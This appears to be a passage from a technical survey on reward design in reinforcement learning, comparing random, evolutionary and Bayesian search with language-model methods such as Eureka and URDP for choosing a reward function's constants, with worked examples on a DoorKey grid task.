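Soft actor-critic, or SAC, is a common algorithm that maximizes reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, which encourages exploration. Suppose the agent can choose between two actions with long-run values of 1.0 and 0.8, and the randomness bonus has a weight of 0.2. SAC's ideal policy then picks the better action with probability

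1 / (1 + exp(−(1.0 − 0.8)/0.2)) ≈ 0.73

Multiplying every reward by 10 raises the probability to more than 0.999, and the agent hardly explores, while dividing by 10 lowers it to about 0.52. For this reason, Dierkes and colleagues added a separate scale factor to their SAC search for two walking tasks.

A DoorKey designer can do the same by trying the whole reward at 0.1, 1 and 10 times its size. Trying all three scales on every assignment would triple the grid to 1,875 runs per seed, so it is worth testing them on a few assignments first. Scaling matters less when the training code normalizes rewards, as the PPO implementation in Faust and colleagues' experiments did.

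### Random and evolutionary search

Random search draws each assignment independently from the allowed region. It needs no model of the score, it works with holes inside conditions, and all the runs can go in parallel. After 50 draws, the chance that at least one is among the best 5% of assignments is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

This doesn't depend on the number of holes. But the best 5% may not be good enough when the useful region is as narrow as the one for the thirst penalty.

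Evolutionary search looks mostly near good assignments. In differential evolution, the algorithm creates a new candidate by taking one assignment from the population and adding a fraction of the difference between two others. If three assignments have door rewards of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 and the fraction is one half, the new value is 0.6 + 0.5 · (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.7. The algorithm then mixes the new values with those of an existing assignment and keeps either the mixture or the existing assignment, whichever scores better. The steps shrink as the population gathers in one region.

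DEHB, the algorithm that Dierkes and colleagues used, combines differential evolution with short trial runs. It trains many candidates briefly and gives longer runs only to the promising ones. They used three run lengths, each three times the one before. For illustration, training 27 candidates for a ninth of the full length, the best nine for a third and the best three in full adds up to the equivalent of nine full runs instead of 27. Short trials could discard good rewards whose agents improve slowly at first. Faust and colleagues saw agents that reached their best performance only very late in training.

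Evolution can also change the structure of the reward. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) applied genetic programming, which recombines and mutates whole programs, to the task with food and water. The evolved rewards beat the best one from the exhaustive search, which could only choose from a fixed list of values. Adding the agent's position as an input improved the result slightly. Adding two or four irrelevant random inputs slowed the search relatively little.

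Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, suggest that reward search is most useful when environments vary, when they change over time, or when agents have little time to learn. William Langdon, who compiled a bibliography of genetic programming, noted that the improvement from reward search seemed slight in the unchanging version of the task and larger in the other cases.

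### Population-based training

Population-based training changes the constants while the agents are learning. For example, twenty agents might start with different assignments. At intervals, the algorithm scores them, replaces the worst with copies of better ones, and slightly alters the copied constants. The search takes twenty training runs, although it may try hundreds of assignments.

*Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, lists two uses of this method for rewards. In a 3D multiplayer video game, the method learned internal rewards for game events, so that agents received guidance before a match ended. In simulated soccer, it adjusted the weights of several shaping rewards together with their discount factors. Both tasks need long training, so restarting it for every assignment of constants is impractical.

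Population-based training produces a schedule of constants instead of a single assignment. A reward for unlocking the door may be large early on and small later, once the agent can do it reliably. Training a new agent on only the final constants may fail, because they were never used to train an agent from scratch. The method therefore suits designers who want a single well-trained agent more than those who want a reusable reward program.

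### Bayesian optimisation

When each training run takes a lot of compute, it is worth choosing the next assignment more carefully. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the scores so far. For any untried assignment, the model predicts a mean score and a standard deviation, which is small near assignments already tried and larger far from them.

*Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard loop in three steps. The algorithm finds the most promising assignment according to its model, trains an agent to score that assignment, and updates the model with the result. The paper uses a modified version of this loop to tune rewards written by a language model.

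A common measure of promise is expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate will beat the best score so far, counting a failure to beat it as zero. With a predicted mean μ, a deviation σ and a best score b, it is

EI = (μ − b)·Φ(z) + σ·φ(z), where z = (μ − b)/σ

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z. Suppose the best DoorKey assignment so far succeeds in 60% of episodes, so b = 0.60, and there are two candidates:

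| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted mean, μ | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Deviation, σ | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| z | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Chance of beating 0.60 | 58% | 42% |
| Expected improvement | 0.051 | 0.077 |

For A, the formula gives 0.02 · 0.579 + 0.10 · 0.391 ≈ 0.051. For B, it gives −0.05 · 0.421 + 0.25 · 0.391 ≈ 0.077. The algorithm tries B, although B has the lower mean and will probably fail to beat the record. If B succeeds, it improves the score by about 0.18 on average, compared with 0.09 for A.

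This method suits sketches with a handful of holes and training runs that take hours or days. It has more trouble with holes inside conditions, because the model relies on similar assignments getting similar scores, and in DoorKey a tiny change in ?2 can switch a penalty on or off. The method also works best when runs finish one after another, because each choice depends on earlier results.

*Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* searches for reward weights by training agents. In its four tasks, simulated robots learn to walk or stand up. Each task's reward has three or four weights, for progress, control effort, impact and survival. Faust and colleagues trained up to 1,000 agents per task, 100 at a time. They chose the first 100 sets of weights at random and the rest with a Gaussian process. For comparison, they also kept the reward fixed and searched over hyperparameters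 (settings of the training algorithm, such as its learning rate).

With SAC, tuning the reward weights beat tuning the hyperparameters on all four tasks. The gains were small on the simpler tasks, but the improvement on the walking humanoid was 489%. With PPO, tuning the reward weights did better on only two of the four tasks. The weights for the walking humanoid also differed between the algorithms. When the score was distance travelled, the weights were 0.91 for progress and 0.34 for impact with SAC, and 0.19 and 0.84 with PPO.

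An earlier project from the same line of work, *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL* (2018), searched the reward weights first and the agent's network sizes afterwards, because searching both at once would have made the space grow exponentially. Mo (2026), in *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, goes further by tuning each reward term separately before recombining them. On the DoorKey grid, separate tuning would need 20 runs per seed instead of 625. But the best reward for picking up the key depends on the penalty for dropping it, so the designer should tune at least those two holes together.

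A related use is in language-model training, where a learned reward model usually gives one score to a whole answer, which gives little information about which words were good. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) uses a shaping function with adjustable weights to spread that score over the individual tokens, the word fragments that the language model produces. Bayesian optimisation searches for weights that lead to a high reward on validation data. That reward still comes from a reward model, so it is weaker evidence of success than counting how often an agent reaches a goal.

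### Gradients through the learner

The methods above treat training as a black box. If the reward depends smoothly on the constants, the search can instead compute how a small change in a constant alters the agent's next update, and how that update alters the task score. Dabney and Barto (2010) did this early on in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, using a calculation similar to the one used to train recurrent neural networks.

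Take an agent that chooses action A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is its only parameter and starts at 0. The sketch pays h for action A. One training step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes θ by

0.1 · h · p · (1 − p) = 0.025·h

Raising h by 1 therefore raises θ by 0.025 and p by about 0.006. If action A adds v to the task score, the same change in h raises the score by about 0.006·v. The search raises h when v is positive and lowers it when v is negative, without training a second agent.

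Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, applied this idea to a task's own reward r plus a shaping reward f that a designer has supplied:

r(s, a) + z(s, a)·f(s, a)

The weight z is a function of the state and action, and the algorithm learns it while the agent trains. Hu and colleagues approximate the gradient in three ways. The first makes the weights an input to the policy and differentiates through that input. The second follows the effect of the weights through only the latest policy update, as in the example above. The third also includes their effect through earlier updates, which takes more computation.

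The methods were tested on cartpole, where an agent moves a cart to balance a pole for up to 200 steps. The agent's own reward is −1 when the pole falls and 0 otherwise. A helpful shaping reward added 0.1 for pushing in the right direction. In the discrete-action version, averaged over 20 runs, PPO alone levelled off at about 170 steps and nearly reached 200 with shaping. In the continuous version, two of the methods raised the average weight from 1 to about 1.5 and 1.8.

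Hu and colleagues then reversed the shaping reward, so that it penalized the correct direction. Adding it directly kept performance low throughout training. Their three methods learned negative weights, which turned the penalty back into a reward. In the continuous version, two of the methods reached about 180 steps and the third reached about 130.

In both tests, agents learned faster with a single weight for all states than with the full weight function. The single weight did less well when the shaping reward helped on one side and hurt on the other. For a reward sketch, this suggests starting with one hole per event and splitting it only if the event means different things in different situations, as dropping the key does before and after unlocking the door.

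Gradients would be less useful in DoorKey. Its sparse default reward gives an agent early in training no evidence that picking up the key helps, so v appears to be zero. In cartpole, by contrast, every failed episode provides a signal. Holes inside conditions are also a problem, because their gradient is zero almost everywhere. The weights also keep changing while the agent learns, as in population-based training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists the relationship between the speed of such changes and the stability of learning as an open question.

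### Searching the learner's settings too

A search can reject good reward constants because training failed with the wrong learning rate. Dierkes and colleagues measured how hyperparameters and reward weights interact on a simulated lunar lander. For each pairing of a hyperparameter with a reward weight, they tried every combination of 100 values of each with ten seeds, for 100,000 training runs per pair. The best weight for distance to the landing pad depended strongly on the hyperparameters. The best weight for tilting hardly depended on them and was mostly near zero.

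They then compared searching over the reward weights alone, the hyperparameters alone, and both together. The PPO searches used the equivalent of 133 full training runs, and the SAC searches used 80. They set the range for each weight by rounding its default up to a power of ten, so a weight of 5 could vary from 0 to 10. The table gives the median task scores with SAC. Lower is better for the lander, and higher is better for the other tasks.

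| Task | Reward weights only | Hyperparameters only | Both, weights at random | Both with DEHB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 175 | 194 | 171 | 177 |
| Ant | 7,927 | 8,282 | 8,064 | 8,199 |
| Humanoid | 5,284 | 4,881 | 5,913 | 6,033 |
| Wiping a table | 108 | 132 | 134 | 136 |

Searching the reward and the hyperparameters together helped most on the humanoid, where the default settings scored 3,273. Neither separate search was reliably better. Tuning the reward did better on the humanoid with SAC, but tuning the hyperparameters did better on the humanoid with PPO and much better at wiping the table. These results qualify Faust and colleagues' finding that reward tuning is the better use of a limited budget.

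In these SAC results, choosing the weights at random came close to DEHB overall and did slightly better on the lander. The hyperparameters were still tuned with DEHB, so the comparison doesn't test pure random search. The results do suggest trying random weights first, especially when there are only three or four holes.

Dierkes and colleagues also ran searches that subtracted the standard deviation of the task score from its mean, to favour consistent agents. On the humanoid with SAC, this reduced the variation from 12% of the score to 1%, and the score rose slightly to 6,103. On the table-wiping task, it did not make the agents more consistent.

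However, tuning the weights can't always make up for a badly written sketch. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) took two reward functions that had produced poor racing agents and adjusted their weights to match a successful reward as closely as possible on recorded trajectories. Retraining with the new weights could improve performance, but it wasn't always enough.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

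When a search picks the assignment with the highest measured score, that score tends to be too high because of chance. Suppose 50 assignments are equally good, and chance shifts each measured score by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of 50 such draws is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score is about 0.11 too high. If the true success rate is 0.60, the designer will see about 0.71.

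More seeds per assignment reduce the error, while more assignments increase it:

| Assignments | Seeds for each | Training runs | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.11 |
| 250 | 1 | 250 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 5 | 250 | 0.05 |

In practice, assignments differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually real, but the designer can't tell how much from the search alone. If the assignments' true scores also vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, about half of the winner's lead over the average is real.

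The remedy is to train new agents on the winning constants, with seeds that the search never used. Dierkes and colleagues used three seeds during the search and ten additional ones for each winner. They also repeated every search five times, which shows whether a good result was luck. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) notes that some of its own results could indicate that the selected rewards fit the search seed and do not generalize.

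It takes less compute to keep the best five assignments and train each with ten fresh seeds, which adds 50 runs. With the same noise, each average is accurate to about 0.016. Picking the best of the five brings back only about 0.02 of the bias.

A lucky training run is less of a problem if the designer wants to keep the trained policy than if they want to reuse the constants. Faust and colleagues' search returns the best trained policy, which they evaluated over 50 trajectories. If that policy came from a lucky training run, it is still a good policy, and only luck in the evaluation makes its score misleading. But a designer who trains a new agent with the same constants can't count on the same luck.

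## Dividing the work between a language model and a numerical search

Most of the searches described so far fill holes in a structure that a person wrote. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models to write the structure from the environment's code and a description of the task. The model returns a complete program, including its constants. A designer can keep those constants, ask the model to revise them after each training run, or replace them with holes for a numerical search to fill.

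### Eureka

Early systems differed in how much of the reward the model wrote. As Yang and colleagues describe them, L2R produced rewards from templates, while Text2Reward produced whole programs that people could help to refine with feedback. Eureka, which appeared in 2023 and became the usual baseline, took the person out of the loop:

1. The language model writes 16 reward programs.
2. The system trains an agent on each program and measures its task score.
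3. It picks the best program and collects statistics on each of that program's reward components during training.
4. The model reads the statistics and writes 16 new programs.

The statistics help because a rising total reward can hide a problem. Yang and colleagues report an example from their own system, which gives the model similar feedback. A robot hand had to spin an object to a target orientation. During training, the reward component for spinning rose from 2.1 to 5.1, but the component for orientation stayed near 0.6 and the success rate ended at 2%.

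A designer who saw this could change the assignment by lowering the weight on spinning, or change the sketch by rewarding spinning only when it brings the object closer to the target. In Eureka, the language model makes both kinds of repair and may mix them in one revision.

### When a model revises the numbers

Yang and colleagues ran Eureka with a version of the language model DeepSeek-V3 from December 2024 and examined the revisions that made agents worse. On tasks from Isaac Gym, a robot simulator, performance fell during the search in 23% of cases. In 75% of those, the model had left the components alone and changed only the constants. (Yang and colleagues call the 23% a share of tasks, but there are only nine Isaac tasks, so they presumably counted runs or revisions.)

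Yang and colleagues don't report what share of Eureka's successful revisions changed only the constants, so this doesn't prove that changing constants is the riskier kind of revision. If that share were also 75%, both kinds would be equally risky. Their examples are more informative because they include the code.

In one attempt at the spinning task, Eureka's program gave the reward

exp(−?1·d) · (1 + tanh(?2·v))

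Here d measures how far the object is from the target orientation, on a scale from 0 to 1, and v is its spinning speed. The language model kept this formula for four rounds and changed only the constants:

| Round | ?1 | ?2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.045 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 0.898 |
| 4 | 10 | 2 | 1.019 |
| 5 | 50 | 2 | 0.955 |

These are human-normalized scores. A score of 0 matches an agent trained on the sparse default reward, and a score of 1 matches an agent trained on the reward that the task's designers wrote.

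The hand performed slightly worse after three rounds of changes than before them. The last change to ?1 made a dense reward sparse. At d = 0.1, the first factor is exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.61 when ?1 = 5, but exp(−5) ≈ 0.007 when ?1 = 50, so the hand now receives almost no reward until the object is nearly in position.

The second example, a humanoid that has to run, went much worse. The reward in Eureka's first program was ?1 times the forward speed, plus a bonus of up to 1 for moving at the average speed of all the simulated robots. With ?1 = 1, the score was 2.27. The model then cut ?1 to 0.2 and later to 0.1, and the score fell to 0.41 and then 0.03. At ?1 = 0.1, running at 3 metres per second adds only 0.3 to the reward per step, while a robot can get the whole bonus by standing still if the others do too.

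Comments in the code give "better scaling" as the reason for the cuts. The prompt that Yang and colleagues print for their own system includes advice to rescale any component much larger than the others. If Eureka's prompt contained similar advice, the cuts were partly due to the instructions, not just the model.

### Screening components by agreement

Yang and colleagues' system, URDP (Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process), works in two loops. In the outer loop, the language model proposes reward components and is prompted to leave the numbers alone. In the inner loop, Bayesian optimisation sets a constant for each component, using the success rates of trained agents.

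The outer loop produces K = 16 reward programs per round. Before training any agents, URDP checks how far the programs agree. Each component r gets an uncertainty score:

U(r) = 1 − (number of programs with a matching component) / K

Two components match if either their text or their meaning is more than 95% similar. A standard Python function compares the text, and a language-embedding model called BGE-M3 compares the meaning. Suppose 12 of the 16 programs for a running task reward forward speed. That component gets U = 1 − 12/16 = 0.25. A penalty for fast joint movements that appears in only one program gets 1 − 1/16 ≈ 0.94. (The printed pseudocode compares each program only with later ones, although the text describes a comparison with all of them. Anyone who implements the method should follow the text.)

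The idea is that a language model that keeps giving the same answer probably knows the task well. A rare component may be a mistake or a good idea that most samples lack. Yang and colleagues found that the human-written rewards often lacked components with scores above 0.9. Removing such components from finished rewards reduced performance by 19% for a walking robot, 83% for an arm opening a cabinet and 51% for two hands lifting an object.

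URDP therefore doesn't discard a component for being rare. It uses the scores and comparisons to save training runs in two ways:

- It groups programs that are nearly identical and trains on only one from each group. Eureka, for example, wrote two rewards for a four-legged robot that differed mainly in the names of their variables, trained an agent on each, and got the same score of 2.012 twice.
- It gives novel programs more attempts at finding good constants. The limit is 10·U(R), where U(R) is a score for the whole program, so a program with U(R) = 0.8 gets up to eight attempts and one with 0.3 gets three.

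The preprint's pseudocode divides by U(R), which would give the most novel programs the fewest attempts. The journal version, published in October 2025, multiplies by U(R), which matches the explanation in both versions.

On a task with another robot hand, lowering the threshold for a match from 95% to 90% made URDP discard more programs, and the final score dropped.

### How the uncertainty scores guide the search

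Ordinary Bayesian optimisation treats all the holes alike. URDP changes two of its formulas so that the uncertainty scores affect where it looks.

The kernel determines how similar the model expects the scores of two assignments to be. URDP uses a common choice, the Matérn kernel with smoothness 2.5, but measures the distance between assignments θ and θ′ differently:

d = √( Σ_j ((θ_j − θ′_j) / U_j)² )

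k = σ² · (1 + √5·d/ℓ + 5d²/(3ℓ²)) · exp(−√5·d/ℓ)

U_j is the uncertainty score of component j, σ² is the variance, and ℓ is the length scale, which Yang and colleagues set to U(R). As a simplified example, suppose σ² = 1, ℓ = 1, and two assignments differ by 0.2 in a single weight. If the weight belongs to the rare joint penalty, with U = 0.94, the distance is 0.21 and the kernel is 0.96. If it belongs to the common speed reward, with U = 0.25, the distance is 0.8 and the kernel is 0.64. The model assumes that small changes to a rare component's weight have little effect, so it needs fewer trials to learn that effect.

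A component that appears in all 16 programs has U = 0, which makes the distance formula divide by zero. A working implementation has to set a small minimum value.

The other change is to expected improvement, the measure that picks the next assignment. URDP multiplies it by

w = exp( −Σ_j U_j·(θ_j − θ*_j)² )

where θ* is the best assignment so far. In the earlier DoorKey example, the algorithm chose candidate B, with an expected improvement of 0.077, over candidate A, with 0.051. Now suppose that B changes the weight of a component with U = 0.94 by 1, while A changes one with U = 0.25 by 1. The products are 0.077 · 0.39 ≈ 0.030 for B and 0.051 · 0.78 ≈ 0.040 for A, so the algorithm tries A instead.

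The factor w depends on the units of the weights. Changing a success bonus from 100 to 90 with U = 0.5 gives w = exp(−50), which rules out the change. The designer should first put all the weights on a similar scale.

The assumption behind both formulas is open to doubt. Yang and colleagues prove that their search converges faster when the task score doesn't depend on the uncertain weights. But they also found that removing an uncertain component, which is the same as setting its weight to zero, could reduce performance by 83%. The better argument for the formulas is that they seem to work, since URDP matched or beat a version with ordinary Bayesian optimisation on the Isaac tasks while using 80% as many trials.

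### Results on 35 tasks

Yang and colleagues tested URDP on nine Isaac Gym tasks, 20 tasks for a pair of robot hands, called Dexterity, and six tasks for robot arms from a benchmark called ManiSkill2. The Isaac results are human-normalized scores and the others are success rates:

| Benchmark | Human-written reward | Text2Reward | Eureka | URDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 1.000 | 1.553 | 1.607 | 3.424 |
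| Dexterity | 0.459 | 0.452 | 0.466 | 0.675 |
| ManiSkill2 | 0.434 | 0.554 | 0.449 | 0.792 |

The text reports gains over Eureka of 132%, 45% and 76%. The last two figures match the table, but the table's scores for the first, 3.424 against Eureka's 1.607, give a gain of 113%. The error appears in both the preprint and the journal version.

Even 113% overstates the gain on a typical Isaac task, because one task accounts for most of it. On the cabinet-opening task, URDP scored 17.13 and Eureka scored 4.8. Without that task, URDP averages about 1.65 and Eureka about 1.20, a gain of 37%. On the two simplest tasks, both systems matched the human-written reward exactly.

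The comparison also stops Eureka early, because Yang and colleagues gave it only as many training runs on each task as URDP had needed to reach its best result. For lifting a cube, that was 15 runs. Eureka tries 16 programs before it revises anything, so it never used its feedback, and its success rate was 0.356. With 96 runs, its success rate was 0.905, compared with 0.906 for URDP.

The same happened almost everywhere. The middle column below averages the per-task results that Eureka achieved when it could keep going:

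| Benchmark | Eureka, URDP's number of runs | Eureka, more runs | URDP | Average runs, Eureka and URDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 1.607 | 3.285 | 3.424 | 69 and 40 |
| Dexterity | 0.466 | 0.669 | 0.675 | 80 and 58 |
| ManiSkill2 | 0.449 | 0.789 | 0.792 | 99 and 32 |

URDP's main advantage is therefore speed. Yang and colleagues report that it needed 52.4% as many training runs as Eureka and 46.6% as many rounds with the language model. The first figure weights each benchmark equally, and pooling the runs from all 35 tasks raises it to about 60%. That still saves a lot of time if each run takes hours, but a designer with plenty of computing power would end up with similar agents using either method.

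To find out where the saving comes from, Yang and colleagues removed parts of URDP and compared results on six tasks. Without the screening, URDP reached similar scores but needed more runs. Scores fell when the language model set the components and the constants together. They also fell when the two loops stayed separate but the language model ran the inner one, so separating the jobs isn't enough without a numerical method for the constants.

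On the spinning task, both loops raised the score. URDP's first program scored 0.929, and tuning its constants raised this by 25% to 1.165. The language model then replaced a component based on distance with one based on spinning speed, which raised the score by another 36% to 1.583 before any further tuning. Tuning the new program's constants added 19%, bringing the score to 1.882.

### Fitting constants to a ranking

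URDP has to train an agent for every assignment it tries. A cheaper approach is to collect some trajectories, have a person or a program say which of two is better, and fit the constants to those judgments. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) applies to the total reward of each trajectory. For a completed program l and trajectories A and B, it gives

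P(A is better) = exp(l(A)) / (exp(l(A)) + exp(l(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(l(A) − l(B))))

If the judge prefers A, the fit tries to reduce the loss −ln P(A is better). Suppose that every hole is an amount, as in most of the DoorKey sketch, and ignore discounting. The difference in total reward is then

l(A) − l(B) = Σ_j ?j·(a_j − b_j)

where a_j and b_j count how often each trajectory earns the reward ?j. Differentiating the loss gives a simple rule. A step with learning rate η adds

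η · (1 − P) · (a_j − b_j)

to each hole. Events that are more common in the better trajectory gain value, and events that are more common in the worse one lose it. The step shrinks as the program comes to agree with the judge.

Take the flawed DoorKey constants from the first example, listed under "Before" in the table below. In trajectory A, the agent picks up the key once, unlocks the door and reaches the goal, which earns 2.1. In trajectory B, it picks up the key and drops it ten times, which earns 3.0. The program gives A only a 29% chance of being better. A judge prefers A, and one step with η = 0.01 changes the constants as follows:

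| Hole | Count in A minus count in B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, ?1 | 1 | 1 | 1.007 |
| Door, ?2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.607 |
| Picking up the key, ?4 | −9 | 0.5 | 0.436 |
| Dropping the key, ?5 | −10 | −0.2 | −0.271 |

Trajectory A now earns 2.05 and B earns 1.65, so the chance that A is better rises to 60%. The fit found the loop without anyone writing the constraint ?4 + ?5 ≤ 0, but only because a trajectory contained the loop. The fit also lowered the reward for picking up the key at all, which isn't what the designer wants. Comparing an agent that fetches the key with one that wanders would push that reward back up.

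This model compares only two trajectories at a time, so unlike the model for demonstrations, it needs no baseline over all possible trajectories. Two of the earlier difficulties remain. Comparing two successful trajectories gives no information about the rewards for the goal and the door, and consistent rankings favour ever larger constants unless the designer adds bounds or a penalty.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, also use a version that treats every judgment as certain. Each one becomes a linear condition on the weights. For the two DoorKey trajectories, it is

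?1 + ?2 − 9·?4 − 10·?5 ≥ ε

with ε a small positive number. This has the same form as a symbolic constraint, so the linear programming that checks a designer's constraints can also find constants that fit the rankings. To choose the next question, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues look for a pair of trajectories that some of the remaining assignments rank one way and some the other. A pair that all of them rank the same way would rule nothing out.

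For holes inside conditions, the designer can use random search or the Gaussian sampler and score each assignment against the rankings, which requires no new training runs.

### Swapping modules and voting on behaviour

R* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2025) combines such a fit with an evolutionary search over structures. It keeps a population of modular reward programs, which a language model mutates by rewriting their code. The search also exchanges whole modules between programs, so useful code can spread without the model having to write it again.

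For instance, one program for lifting an object might have a good module for grasping, and another might have a good module for raising the arm. Combining these modules could work better than either program alone, but their constants may not suit each other. If grasping earned up to 10 points in one program and lifting earned up to 1 in the other, an agent trained on the combined program may hold on to the object and never lift it. Li and colleagues therefore treat the constants as a separate problem.

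The language model writes several critic functions to produce rankings without a person. Each critic compares two short segments of trajectories and labels one as better. Preference learning, the general name for methods like the one above, then fits the constants to these labels. *R* uses a pair of segments only if at least three of five critics agree on the label.

Voting reduces random mistakes. If each critic were right 80% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of five would be right 94% of the time. But the same language model writes all five, so they may share a misunderstanding of the task, which voting wouldn't correct. If every critic has to pick one of two segments, at least three of the five always agree, so the threshold can discard a pair only if critics can also call a tie.

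Labels are more practical than task scores because they describe behaviour and don't depend on the reward program. When the search produces a new structure, it can run the new program on segments that are already labelled, whereas URDP has to train new agents to tune one.

Li and colleagues tested R* on eight robot-manipulation tasks from Isaac Gym and Dexterity. They report that agents learned faster and succeeded more often with R* than with Eureka, and that R*'s rewards outperformed human-designed ones. Since they compared R* with Eureka rather than URDP, the results don't show whether rankings are a better basis for choosing the constants than URDP's training runs.

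A forerunner, *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (2024), also corrected a language model's constants with rankings. It ran the robot, looked for disagreements between rankings of the behaviour, and adjusted the constants to reduce them. The method adjusted rewards produced by Text2Reward, and updating the constants during training gave better final performance than keeping them fixed. The paper compares the changing reward to a curriculum, which raises the question, as with population-based training, of whether the final constants work alone. On a cube-picking task, the paper also trained agents on the final reward and found that it could produce an optimal policy.

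### Who sets the constants

The methods differ most in where the constants come from:

| Method | What sets the constants | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | The language model | Task scores and component statistics |
| URDP, by Yang and colleagues | Bayesian optimisation | Task scores of trained agents |
| R*, by Li and colleagues | Preference learning | Votes of generated critics |
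| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | Preference learning or linear programming | Rankings of imagined trajectories |

Mo's 2026 method belongs in the same group as URDP, although it tunes each reward term separately before combining them. *R²E* (2026) changes how the language model searches by giving it three roles, Explorer, Guardian and Evolver, to balance wide exploration with cautious refinement. It also keeps a pool of the best rewards so far, so a bad revision can't erase earlier progress. This would have helped Eureka on the running task, where the first round was the best. *R²E* doesn't settle when the search should stop or how to learn from rewards that failed.

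A designer can still use symbolic constraints. After the language model has written a program, the designer can replace its numbers with holes, look for loops and pass the resulting conditions to the numerical search. Linear conditions are easy to add to preference learning, and Bayesian optimisation can skip assignments that violate the conditions. The constraints matter most for methods that use rankings, because the ranked trajectories may never include one that exploits a loop.

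### Whether language models set constants badly

The case for dividing the work depends on language models being better at writing reward components than at choosing numbers. The most direct evidence comes from a test of URDP's inner loop, where the language model did worse than Bayesian optimisation with the same number of training runs. That test used the DeepSeek model from December 2024. Yang and colleagues also tried URDP with Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 and got consistent results, but neither is newer than the DeepSeek model.

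Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. In URDP's version of the running task, tuning raised the score from 1.428 to 2.132, a gain of 49%. The program was

exp(?1·v·Δt) + exp(?2·v·Δt)

where v is the forward speed and Δt the length of a time step. Tuning changed ?1 from 10 to 10.44 and ?2 from 0.1 to 0.36. If a step lasts a sixtieth of a second, a robot running at 5 metres per second earns 3.31 per step before tuning and 3.42 after it. It is hard to see why a 3% change in reward would make the robot so much better. The inner loop keeps the best of several training runs, so much of the gain may be luck.

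The language model's constants were also close to the tuned ones in the printed examples. The largest change was from 0.1 to 0.36, and most were much smaller. A model may therefore be good at choosing the rough size of a constant, which helps set the range of a search, even if its later revisions make things worse.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran a test with a newer model, a preview of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, in three simulations. An agent sets lockdown rules during a pandemic, gives insulin to a patient with diabetes, or controls vehicles on a highway. For each simulation they had two known reward functions, which they aimed to recover from a description in words.

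In one condition, Gemini wrote the whole reward program. In the other, a conversation between two copies of Gemini, one playing a stakeholder and one a facilitator, produced a few reward features. The system then invented pairs of trajectories by choosing random feature totals, without running the simulation. Gemini read the description and chose the better trajectory in each pair, and a linear program found weights that fit the choices. To make the comparisons easier, the trajectories in each pair differed in at most two features.

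Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then ranked 500 real trajectories by the recovered reward and by the true one. A result of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. These are averages over three runs, with standard errors, for the most detailed descriptions:

| Reward to recover | Gemini writes the reward | Gemini ranks, a fit sets the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin: health risk | 0.21 ± 0.17 | 0.84 ± 0.00 |
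| Insulin: cost and risk of death | 0.84 ± 0.12 | 0.95 ± 0.00 |
| Pandemic: strict, steady rules | 0.58 ± 0.19 | 0.71 ± 0.07 |
| Traffic: speed and safe distances | 0.17 ± 0.01 | 0.20 ± 0.20 |
| Traffic: speed only | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.97 ± 0.03 |

The fitted weights usually gave a better result than direct writing, which got its only perfect score on a reward with a single term, where there was nothing to balance. This fits the claim that language models struggle with weights. But with a less detailed description of the first traffic reward, direct writing did better.

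The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of choosing different numbers, because the two conditions also used different features. The detailed descriptions even included the correct trade-offs. In the description of the first insulin reward, one unit of a squared risk measure was to count as much as one unit of insulin. Gemini still scored only 0.21, hardly better than its 0.16 with no description of the reward. The problem was most likely the shape of the risk measure, a complicated function of blood sugar that the description didn't specify, and better weights wouldn't have fixed that. Gemini also couldn't revise its reward after seeing an agent trained on it, which Eureka would have allowed.

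A cleaner test would fix one sketch and give a current language model, Bayesian optimisation and random search the same number of training runs to fill its holes. Random search should be included because Dierkes and colleagues found that random reward weights did nearly as well as a more sophisticated search. Until someone runs this test, a designer who can do twenty or more training runs should start from the language model's numbers and let a numerical method adjust them. With only two or three runs, a statistical model has too little data to be much use, and it is better to keep the language model's numbers or fit the constants to rankings.

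## How filled-in sketches compare with hand-written and learned rewards

Instead of writing a reward sketch, a designer could write the whole reward by hand or train a neural network to provide it. The most direct comparisons come from two sets of maze experiments, one that Zhou and Li ran when they introduced the method and one in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*.

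### The maze experiments

Zhou and Li wrote a sketch and a symbolic constraint for each of their three MiniGrid tasks. They filled the holes in a small maze, using ten demonstrations, and then trained new agents on the completed reward in larger mazes:

| Task | Maze used to fill the holes | Larger mazes |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 8 × 8 | 16 × 16 |
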